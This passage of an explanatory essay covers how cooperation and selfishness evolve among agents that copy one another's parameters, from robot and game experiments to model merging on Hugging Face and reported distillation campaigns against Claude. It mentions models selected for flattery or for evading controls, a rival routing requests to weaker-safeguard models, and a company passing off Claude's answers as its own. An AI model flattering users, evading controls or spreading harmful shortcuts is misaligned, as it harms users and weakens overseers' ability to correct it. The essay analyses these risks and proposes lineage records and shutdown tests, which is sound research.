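In other experiments, agents can gain at one another's expense, which no model could do in the merging and distillation experiments. These agents also inherit behaviour, and in some of the experiments they take parameters from one another. Most are simulated robots or players of simple video games, with networks that are tiny compared with a language model's. The experiments still show whether relatedness predicts how agents with evolved neural networks treat one another, and which kinds of exchange favour cooperation.

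### Programs and robots with known relatives

Tierra is the oldest of these experiments. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray complains that biologists have had only one instance of life to study, and Tierra supplied an artificial one. After the parasites described earlier, and the parasites that preyed on them, Tierra's communities became genetically uniform. Programs then evolved that could copy themselves only in groups, by passing control of the processor to one another. Cheats soon settled between these programs, briefly took control and made the others copy the cheats' code. Ray told the University of Delaware magazine Messenger that the programs kept coming up with ways to exploit each other.

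Being nearly identical did not protect the cooperators. This fits Hamilton's rule, since likeness that a whole population shares adds nothing to relatedness.

Later researchers set relatedness directly. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes 100 simulated robots that foraged in pairs and could help their partners. Each robot's partner was a random member of the population (relatedness 0) in one condition and a clone (relatedness 1) in the other. The researchers ran ten simulations of each condition for 500 generations. With clones, the rate of helping rose to a high level. With random partners, the robots evolved to avoid helping, and the rate fell below that of accidental helping, which the researchers measured by making the partner invisible.

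Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested Hamilton's rule in simulated groups of foraging robots in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes an earlier task of this kind, in which ten robots push tokens to a white wall. A robot can push a small token alone, and only that robot earns a point. A large token needs at least two robots, but all ten earn a point, so the group gains ten points and even robots that did not push get a share.

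According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, unrelated robots evolved to push small tokens, while related robots cooperated to push large ones even though this lowered their own fitness. The results also matched Hamilton's rule quantitatively. The rule could have failed here because, as Waibel and colleagues note, it assumes that selection is weak and that costs and benefits are additive. But the experimenters set relatedness by choosing which robots went into each group. Testing the effect of parameter exchange requires robots that pass their weights to one another.

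### Robots that broadcast their weights

In 2010 Nicolas Bredeche and Jean-Marc Montanier introduced mEDEA, an algorithm in which all inheritance runs through exchange. Each robot has a "genome" that lists the weights of its neural network, and every robot follows the same routine:

1. It moves and feeds for a fixed lifetime, such as 400 time steps, under the control of its current genome.
2. It continually broadcasts slightly mutated copies of that genome over a short range, and stores any genomes it receives.
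3. At the end of the lifetime, it deletes its own genome and picks one of the stored genomes at random.
4. It empties the store and starts again. A robot that has received no genome stays still until one arrives.

Selection acts only on a genome's ability to spread, as *Evolution of a Functionally Diverse Swarm via a Novel Decentralised Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2018) explains. No program scores the robots; a genome does well if its robot meets many others and avoids running out of energy. *Comparison of Selection Methods in On-line Distributed Evolutionary Robotics* (2015) describes the robots as the genomes' vehicles, much as Dawkins describes organisms.

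Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto (2017), in *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*, point out that robots which pass on their genomes when they meet can evolve to seek out other robots. This gives a genome more control over its own spread than an ordinary adapter has.

Montanier and Bredeche, in *Surviving the Tragedy of Commons*, used mEDEA to study altruism toward robots that share a food supply. They simulated 100 robots and 800 food items, each holding 50 units of energy. A robot used one unit per time step and could choose how much of an item to eat. The delay before the item grew back depended on that choice:

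delay = (energy eaten / 50) × maximum delay

If the maximum delay is 400 steps, an item disappears for 400 steps when a robot eats all of it and for 200 when a robot eats half. Montanier and Bredeche measured altruism as the energy a robot had room for but left behind.

They tried 16 maximum delays between 25 and 400 steps, with 600 runs of 800 generations for each. The robots regularly left some food for others when the maximum was at least 100 steps, but left almost none when it was shorter. So altruism evolved even though every robot gave up its own genome after each lifetime. The random choice among stored genomes resembles the random replacement that favoured honest adapters in the earlier freight example. The robots also meet the condition that Dimitriu and colleagues identified in bacteria, because they exchange genomes with the neighbours that compete with them for food.

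The experiment doesn't show that exchange caused the altruism, because all inheritance in mEDEA happens through exchange and there is no version without it to compare. Montanier and Bredeche did change how robots chose among the genomes they had received. Each robot compared three stored genomes and took the one most similar to the genome it had just used. Altruism roughly doubled, but fewer robots remained active. The change favours kin, and it also favours genomes that resemble their neighbours' genomes, whatever behaviour those genomes produce.

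In the original version, too, more altruism did not always help the group. When Montanier and Bredeche cut an evolved population's maximum delay from 400 steps to 200, the robots briefly ate more and a larger number stayed active. Then altruism rose again and the number of active robots fell. Selection in mEDEA favours genomes that spread, which are not necessarily the ones that keep the most robots active.

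In a later study, *Evolution of Altruism and Spatial Dispersion*, Montanier and Bredeche lengthened the maximum delay before food grew back by 80 steps every ten generations until the robots died out. In 500 runs, the robots left nothing while food grew back quickly, but began leaving about 5 of the 50 units as soon as the delay started to lengthen. For comparison, the researchers required some populations always to leave 5 units and others always to leave 40. More populations survived under the 5-unit rule at first, but more survived under the 40-unit rule once conditions became severe. Robots that could evolve their own restraint coped fairly well throughout, but for a time fewer of their populations survived than under the 40-unit rule, which shows that evolved restraint can be too weak for a group's needs as well as too strong.

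The later study also links altruism to movement. When the researchers tested the evolved robots in identical conditions, those from the 40-unit populations roamed less and met fewer others than those from the 5-unit populations. This fits the theory, because robots that stay in one area are more likely to have relatives nearby. During evolution, though, the more altruistic robots roamed more when food was scarce. Montanier and Bredeche suggest that the number of active robots and the supply of food also affected how far the robots travelled.

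### Copying the strongest agents

Population based training, a method AI developers use, chooses which model's parameters to copy by score, whereas mEDEA chooses at random. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced it at DeepMind in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* to tune hyperparameters, settings such as the size of each training step. A population of models trains in parallel, each with its own settings, and a program periodically ranks them by score. In one version, a model in the bottom 20 per cent copies the weights and settings of a random model from the top 20 per cent. The program then multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, and training continues.

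This is copying the winner, one of the two copying rules in the earlier calculations, and it involves no averaging. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes the weak model as discarding its own state, so it loses both its learned weights and its settings.

The method works well when each model performs a task alone. Jaderberg and colleagues compared it with training the same number of models on randomly chosen settings, without copying. The method raised the best agent's score from 93 to 106 per cent of human performance in a set of 3D navigation and puzzle games, from 147 to 181 per cent on four Atari games, and from 36 to 39 per cent on six small StarCraft II tasks. Populations of ten or fewer gave poorer and less consistent results, because copying the leaders can leave too little variety for further improvement. Populations of 20 to 40 mostly avoided this problem.

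None of these results depends on how agents treat one another. If an agent can raise its score by exploiting others, the same ranking will favour that agent, and the earlier calculations predict that copying will then spread selfishness.

### Separating what agents want from what they can do

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) tested this prediction in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. They applied population-based training to 50 agents that played two video games in groups of five. In Cleanup, players earn a point for each apple they collect, but apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so players who quickly pick everything destroy the supply. In both games, a player can also give up one point to make another player lose 50.

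Each agent has a policy network, which chooses its actions, and may also have a reward network, which affects what the policy network learns to pursue. The reward network is very small, with only 14 weights. It takes the recent scores of all five players and turns them into an additional reward:

total reward = own score + output of the reward network

The policy network learns during play, while the reward network changes only through copying and small random mutations. If the reward network's output rises when other players do well, the policy network learns to help them. This extra reward affects learning, but only real points count in the competition to be copied, so an agent that learns to clean for others can lose.

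Wang and colleagues compared ways of grouping the agents and assigning reward networks. The table gives the results for the version in which reward networks respond to recent scores.

| How agents form groups | Reward network | Group's total in Cleanup | Group's total in Harvest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | None | About 0 | About 400 |
| At random | One per agent | No better | Moderately better |
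| By past cooperation | None | No better | No better |
| By past cooperation | One per agent | Very high | Very high |
| At random | One shared by all five players | Very high | Very high |

The first row is ordinary population-based training. In Cleanup, the agents stopped producing apples, and their result of 400 in Harvest is what a group gets if everyone picks as fast as possible. Copying the winner left the groups with poor results, as the calculations would suggest, although the agents' own learning also pushed them toward selfish play. Giving each agent a reward network hardly helped when agents were grouped at random, because the networks tended to evolve selfishly too.

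Grouping by past cooperation placed together agents that had cleaned a lot in Cleanup and agents that had earned less than average in Harvest. Under Hamilton's rule, this kind of assortment should favor cooperation, but it had no effect without a reward network to give agents a heritable motive to cooperate. This is probably because agents rewarded only for their own apples soon unlearn any cooperation they began with.

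Wang and colleagues kept policy networks and reward networks in separate populations. For each game, they drew five policy networks and gave them all the same reward network. They then selected policy networks by each player's own score, which still shaped skill, and reward networks by the group's total score, which shaped motive. Randomly formed groups trained this way did as well as groups of proven cooperators, and as well as agents given a hand-designed dislike of inequality.

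Using the group's total gives cooperation no advantage beyond the one it gets from sharing the network. When all five players have the same reward network, its carriers' scores add up to the group's total, so ranking reward networks by their carriers' average score would give the same order. The advantage comes from the experimenters putting the same reward network into every player, which makes the players in each game fully related at that network, even though their policy networks differ.

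Wang and colleagues compare their interchangeable networks to plasmids, and cite Mc Ginty and colleagues on how plasmids can support cooperation. The comparison leaves out the main difficulty in that work, which is that plasmids without the cooperative gene can exploit those that have it. In the shared design, selfish and generous reward networks are never used in the same game, so a selfish one cannot exploit a generous one. A selfish adapter in an open market would constantly interact with honest ones and could exploit them.

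The evolved motives also differed between the games. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to find other players' rewards rewarding, but Harvest seemed to require a more complicated response that restrained overpicking. An adapter that makes agents cooperate in one market might therefore fail to do so in another. Wang and colleagues gave every agent perfect knowledge of the others' scores, and suggest adding noise or deception in future work.

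### Language-model agents that share experience

In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) evolved coding agents that inherited code instead of model parameters. The underlying Claude and GPT models stayed fixed, while the code around them changed, including the tools, the prompts and the order in which the agent works. In each round, two parent agents pooled their past code changes and the record of a failed attempt at a task. Each agent then used the pool to rewrite its own code.

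Weng and colleagues compared this sharing method with a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which each agent learns only from its own lineage. Both methods produced the same number of agents. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to repair real software, the best agent from the sharing method solved 71.0 per cent of tasks, while the best from separate lineages solved 56.7 per cent. On Polyglot, which tests several programming languages, the scores were 88.3 and 68.3 per cent.

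The gain came largely from combining inventions. Of nine important tools that appeared during the experiment, the best sharing agent had eight and the best agent from separate lineages had five. The other four had also appeared in the separate lineages, but in branches that died out or never passed them on. Gilestro found the same advantage when merging specialist adapters, but here agents read and adapted one another's code, which avoided the dilution that averaging causes. The improved code also worked when Weng and colleagues replaced the underlying model with other GPT or Claude models, so code can move between model families far more easily than an adapter can.

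Sharing also helped agents recover from faults. Weng and colleagues inserted bugs into agents' code in five trials. An agent paired with a working relative needed 1.4 rounds on average to repair itself, compared with 5 for an agent on its own. Sharing could presumably also spread a harmful shortcut if the shortcut raised test scores, but Weng and colleagues did not look for this.

Weng and colleagues call the group the fundamental unit of evolution, but their selection rule still ranks agents one at a time:

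parent score = task performance × √novelty

Novelty measures how much the set of tasks an agent solves differs from the sets its most similar neighbours solve. An agent with a performance of 0.6 and a novelty of 0.04 scores 0.12, which is less than the 0.15 scored by an agent with a performance of 0.5 and a novelty of 0.09. The two agents with the highest scores become parents. Groups never compete with each other, so this is not the group selection that favoured cooperation in the video games. An agent also cannot raise its test score by exploiting another agent, or refuse to share what it has learned.

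Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Organon*, describe a language-model agent that evolves a population of programs and rewrites its own search methods. The agent can change how it picks parents and which programs it keeps, but not the official scoring program. In tests on 21 computing problems, it did well against other evolutionary methods. Its programs compete for places in the population but don't interact in a shared dilemma. Ahmed and colleagues also warn that shared experience in teams of agents can "amplify leader-following and premature consensus", much as copying the leaders hurts small populations in population-based training.

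None of these experiments combines weight exchange, selection and a social dilemma in language models. The experiments with mEDEA robots and Wang and colleagues' game players combine all three, but at a much smaller scale. The networks in the later mEDEA study had 83 weights, while the phone adapter described earlier had 17.4 million. A closer test would let language-model agents exchange adapters while competing for customers or a limited resource, and compare them with agents that could not exchange anything.

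### What the experimenters decided in advance

Even a larger test of this kind would depend on its designers' choices. Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012), in *Embodied artificial evolution*, observe that experimenters can design and manipulate every component of evolution inside a computer. They can therefore isolate a cause, as Wang and colleagues did by changing who shared a reward network. But because experimenters choose the conditions, an experiment can show that cooperation evolves under certain conditions without showing how common those conditions are.

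The payoffs are one such choice. In the first mEDEA study, altruism appeared once food could take 100 steps to grow back. We can't learn from a simulation how long a freight market takes to recover from a period of bluffing, or how much an honest agent loses by waiting.

Grouping is even harder to reproduce outside the laboratory. Wang and colleagues could sort agents in Cleanup by the number of steps each one spent cleaning, which the agents could not falsify. A company that wants to deal only with honest agents must rely on reputation or testing, both of which a dishonest agent may be able to manipulate. No one can give all competitors the same reward network before each transaction, either.

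It is also hard to measure an agent's contribution to a group. Bredeche and colleagues note that every task-based study in their review scored robots individually, even though collective work often calls for judging the group. In a simulation, researchers can replay the same events without one robot and see how much worse the group does. Developers can't replay a market this way, so they may copy an agent that took credit for others' work.

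Whether exchange is compulsory may matter most. A mEDEA robot must broadcast its genome and later give it up, and a weak model in population-based training must copy a stronger one, but companies can keep their weights private or refuse someone else's. In the earlier calculation, the developer of a selfish model can gain by staying out of a merger, and Gilestro's lineages stopped merging altogether when they were free to decline. An experiment that imposes exchange cannot show whether competitors would keep exchanging once it put them at a disadvantage.

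The populations also include no people. When robots leave food or players leave apples, other robots and players benefit, and the food has no interests. Similar restraint could lead freight agents to bluff less if the shared resource were shippers' trust, but if it were shippers' money, the agents might instead learn to overcharge each shipper a little less so that they could keep doing it longer.

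## How models in use copy from one another, and who does the selecting

Outside the laboratory, no experimenter decides which models copy from which. Developers of open models leave a partial public record of what they copied. Companies that keep their weights private leave much less, and the public evidence about copying between them is mostly accusations and denials.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

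Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. People who upload a model can tag it with the name of the model they made it from, and the researchers used these tags to build family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants in a tree of five generations. Of its 18 children, 5 were fine-tuned models and 13 were quantizations, which are copies with less precise weights that need less memory. Only two children, both fine-tuned, had children of their own. Some other families reached nearly 40 generations.

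Laufer and colleagues measured how alike related models are by comparing the models' descriptions, not their weights. They compared tags for licence, language, task and so on, and repeated the comparison with model cards, the documents that explain what a model is for. Models from the same family were more alike than random pairs. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like the parent.

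Random mutation would have the opposite effect, making siblings less alike than a parent and child. Suppose a parent has ten traits, and each child has a 20 per cent chance of changing each trait to something no sibling has. A child then shares eight traits with its parent on average, but two siblings share only 6.4, because a trait must stay the same in both. If every child instead changes the same two traits in the same way, siblings share all ten traits with each other but only eight with the parent. Laufer and colleagues conclude that models change fast, and mostly in the same directions, as developers adapt them.

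| Trait | Change from parent to child | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence | Differs in 15% of cases | Toward fewer restrictions |
| Task | Differs in 23% of cases | From basic processing of text or speech toward generation and classification |
| Languages | Child usually lists fewer | Toward English only |
| Model card | Child's is about half as long | Toward automatically generated text |

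When developers change a model's licence, they can remove protections for people. The licence for Google's Gemma models forbids some uses, such as sexual chatbots, and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. Developers who change this licence most often choose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such terms. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the pressure on developers to be open outweighs their fear of legal enforcement.

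The study compares children with their parents, so this drift belongs to the Price equation's transmission term and is not evidence of selection. To show selection for permissive licences, researchers would have to find that models with those licences leave more descendants. Some of the likeness between siblings may come from software that fills in the same text for every user.

The study's traits are also a poor guide to how models treat others, since two models can share a licence, a language and a task even if only one of them bluffs. Laufer and colleagues suggest that future work could test whether relatedness predicts cooperation in this ecosystem. To apply Hamilton's rule, that work would need to measure how similar models are in the cooperative behaviour itself.

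### Merges and missing parents

In an undated blog post, Armstrong describes how people find the model variants that score best on some benchmark, or that they most enjoy using, and merge them to see what happens. Armstrong thinks this seems to meet Lewontin's conditions. The post dates from when Hugging Face had 79,000 text-generation models. On 23 November 2026 it had 3,265,679 models, of which 441,895 were tagged for text generation, according to *Spanner* (2026).

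Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their main analysis, partly because a model with two parents does not fit into a tree. They found merges considerably rarer than other kinds of derivative. But merges are common on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. *Model Merging* (2026) estimates that roughly 30 per cent of the models there are direct results of merging, and Song and Zheng note that some merged models have reached the top. Merging may raise scores, or people who merge models may be keener to enter them. The 30 per cent applies only to the leaderboard, not to the whole site. Laufer and colleagues expect that if merging becomes more popular, nearly all models on the site could end up connected in a single network.

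The record of which models were copied from which has many gaps. *modelDNA* (2026) cites an earlier survey in which more than 60 per cent of models on the site had no documented parent. Researchers can fill some of the gaps by comparing weights. Suppose one weight is 0.2 in one possible parent, 0.6 in another and 0.5 in the child. A merge of a quarter of the first parent and three quarters of the second would produce that value. One weight isn't enough to prove a merge, but if the same proportions fit thousands of weights, a merge is the most likely explanation. *modelDNA* describes a method that finds the best-fitting proportions from a sample of weights, and tests it on merges whose recipes are public.

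### Copying between companies that keep their weights private

Rivals that lack the weights of the leading closed models have to rely on distillation. OpenAI began raising concerns about this after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. In a February 2026 memo to a congressional committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on US companies and of using "new, obfuscated methods" to evade OpenAI's defences (Taipei Times, 2026). In September it accused another Chinese company, Moonshot, of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Mahmood told Congress in April that Google and xAI had made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

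In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It said one of them, SenseTime, had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. The table gives Anthropic's minimum counts for the other six.

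| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | None | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

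According to Anthropic, the companies mostly wanted Claude's skills in coding, reasoning and using tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Zhipu first tried to extract the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model, then switched to an older Claude model and another US company's leading model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. Weak safeguards can therefore give a model something like a transmission advantage, because rivals can copy it more easily.

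Anthropic warns that its safeguards against misuse do not transfer to models that rivals distil from Claude. Some safeguards, such as filters and account bans, work outside the model, so a model trained on Claude's answers could not learn them. It might learn Claude's own tendency to refuse harmful requests, but a company that collects answers about coding has little reason to include refusals. In Anthropic's experiments, distillation could also help a model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the training exchanges contained little about either.

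Companies can also use another company's model to train their own models to have a disposition they choose. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects.

The accused companies have answered only some of these claims. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February accusations. Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment in June (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

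Moonshot did respond in July, when the strong results of its new Kimi K3 model led to rumours of distillation. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, said the gains came from original architecture, not from distilling existing models (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). Michael Kratsios, a White House official, then claimed that K3 drew on Fable. A Moonshot employee replied that Fable had come out only 15 days before K3, so doing all the work in that time would have been a Guinness record (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

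Some outside researchers agreed. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute thought two weeks was too short to distil that much data, train a model and release it (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Others pointed to a lack of evidence (Shen, 2026: *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The timing is a good reason to doubt that K3 came from Fable, but it does not rule out that Moonshot copied from older Claude models, as Anthropic had accused it of doing in February.

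The number of exchanges also does not measure how much a student model learned from them. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom SiliconANGLE also quotes, thinks distillation matters less as Chinese models approach the frontier and developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled US models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. The ministry called the allegations groundless, Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. It had said in July that many US companies had distilled Chinese models,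 so companies in each country may be copying the other's models.

A company can also choose not to copy. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

If Anthropic's account is right, several competitors have learned some of the same skills from one teacher. That makes them more alike, but it raises their relatedness only if they interact more often than they would by chance and many of their other competitors lack the same habits. The companies also build on different base models, so the experiments on hidden traits suggest that dispositions absent from the training examples would pass between them only weakly.

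### Developers, users, leaderboards and automated pipelines

Users and developers exert different selection pressures on models, even on the same site. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the most downloaded model was a detector of explicit images, but the model with the most children, meaning models that developers built from it, was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator.

Users can change their choices quickly. Chen and Li cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. In the week to 6 September 2026, Tencent's Hy4-preview handled 14.7 trillion tokens (small pieces of text), compared with about 3 trillion the week before. Four of the five most-used models that week were Chinese. These figures measure the volume of text, not whether users were satisfied, and a model's usage can rise because it is cheap or free to try as well as because it is good.

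Users may also reward the wrong model. Anthropic says that over ten days Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Customers who liked the answers would have credited Kimi, so their business would have rewarded Moonshot for Claude's behaviour.

Cowen returned to the subject in March 2026, in Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*. He argues that a model "reproduces" when it pleases customers, because they buy the next version and so fund more like it. This favours useful models, but also sycophantic ones. Armed forces, by contrast, want extreme obedience, so Cowen thinks the main danger from military AI comes from evil or mistaken people giving the orders. He concludes that the selection pressures on AI are otherwise relatively benign, and suggests that a larger consumer market could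 counterbalance the military one.

This argument is weaker when, as with the bluffing freight agent, the AI harms someone other than the customer.

Cowen also sees no AI equivalent of a mechanism from human evolution. Some women may prefer unfaithful men, who are bad for them, because their sons may also be unfaithful and spread the women's genes more widely. Merging models for a leaderboard may come close to this. A developer who picks a high-scoring parent is likely to get a high-scoring child, which other developers then pick as a parent for the same reason. The weights can keep spreading this way even if the models are of little use to anyone.

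Automated pipelines do some of the choosing too. Gilestro uses "operator" for whoever runs a population of models, whether a laboratory, a company or an automated pipeline. He notes that synthetic data make up more than 98 per cent of alignment training in documented cases at leading developers. AI models also judge other models' work. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning, and Zhipu and Xiaomi had it judge the quality of answers. If Claude gave high marks to flattery, those companies could end up with flattering models even if Claude never flattered anyone. Humans still choose the grader and can replace it, but they need not look at each answer it rewards.

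Developers can also select against bad behaviour before customers see it, by withholding a model that fails their safety tests. But they can still reuse that model's training data, code or weights, so the cause of the failure could end up in a successor that passes the tests.

Download, usage and leaderboard figures do not show whether a behavior such as cheating helps a model spread, because they do not include how often each model cheats.

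### What records would reveal a harmful module

Rana and Singh want regulators to ask "Can this system become a lineage?" as well as how capable it is. They propose assessing five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances
- whether its prompts, memories, adapters, code or other parts persist from one version to the next
- whether it can vary, for example through fine-tuning, merging or rewriting itself
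- what selects among the variants, such as benchmarks, market performance or success at evading controls
- what it can reach in the outside world, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

Besides the lineage records and bans on self-deployment described earlier, Rana and Singh want developers to sign each variant of an agent and be able to revoke it, to run agents in isolated environments, and to test in advance that they can shut the agents down. They call their thresholds for the five properties measurable but give no levels. It is easy to check whether an agent can buy cloud computing, for example, but much harder to decide how much persistence from one version to the next is too much.

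Their assessment also looks at one system at a time, so it could miss an adapter that many developers copy by hand. Revoking such an adapter would stop people from using the signed file, but it would not remove the adapter's influence from models already merged with it or from student models trained on its host's answers.

To detect a module spreading at its users' expense, investigators would need to record at least the following:

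- **Identity.** Each adapter and training dataset needs a fingerprint, and each merge needs a list of its parents and their proportions. Distilled models need a record of their teachers, because their weights may contain no recognisable trace of them.
- **Installations and removals.** The record should give the date, the agent, and the person or program that made the choice, along with the test score or other reason behind it.
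- **The fate of the hosts.** This includes how much business each agent won, whether its operator shut it down, and how many later agents developers made from it. It must cover failed agents as well as popular ones.
- **Behaviour with and without the module.** Testers should run the same base model both ways, and test again after a merge.
- **Effects on people.** Investigators need to know what happened to customers and to others who deal with the agent, including losses that nobody complained about.

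Installations and shutdowns need separate records because a count of carriers can be misleading. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 freight agents start the year with a certain adapter. Operators shut down 20 of these carriers and 90 of the other 900 agents, so carriers are shut down at twice the rate. But 60 of the surviving agents without the adapter install it. By the end of the year, 140 of the 890 remaining agents have it, and its share has risen from 10 per cent to almost 16. The adapter spread through installation even though its carriers did worse, which the count alone would not show.

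These figures still would not prove that the adapter caused the failures, since struggling companies might be more likely to try it. Operators could test this by installing it in a random half of similar agents and comparing the results. If they also recorded what shippers paid, the trial could show whether the adapter harmed shippers. Investigators would then have to compare the adapter with a harmless version to find out whether the harmful behaviour helped it spread or was just copied along with it.
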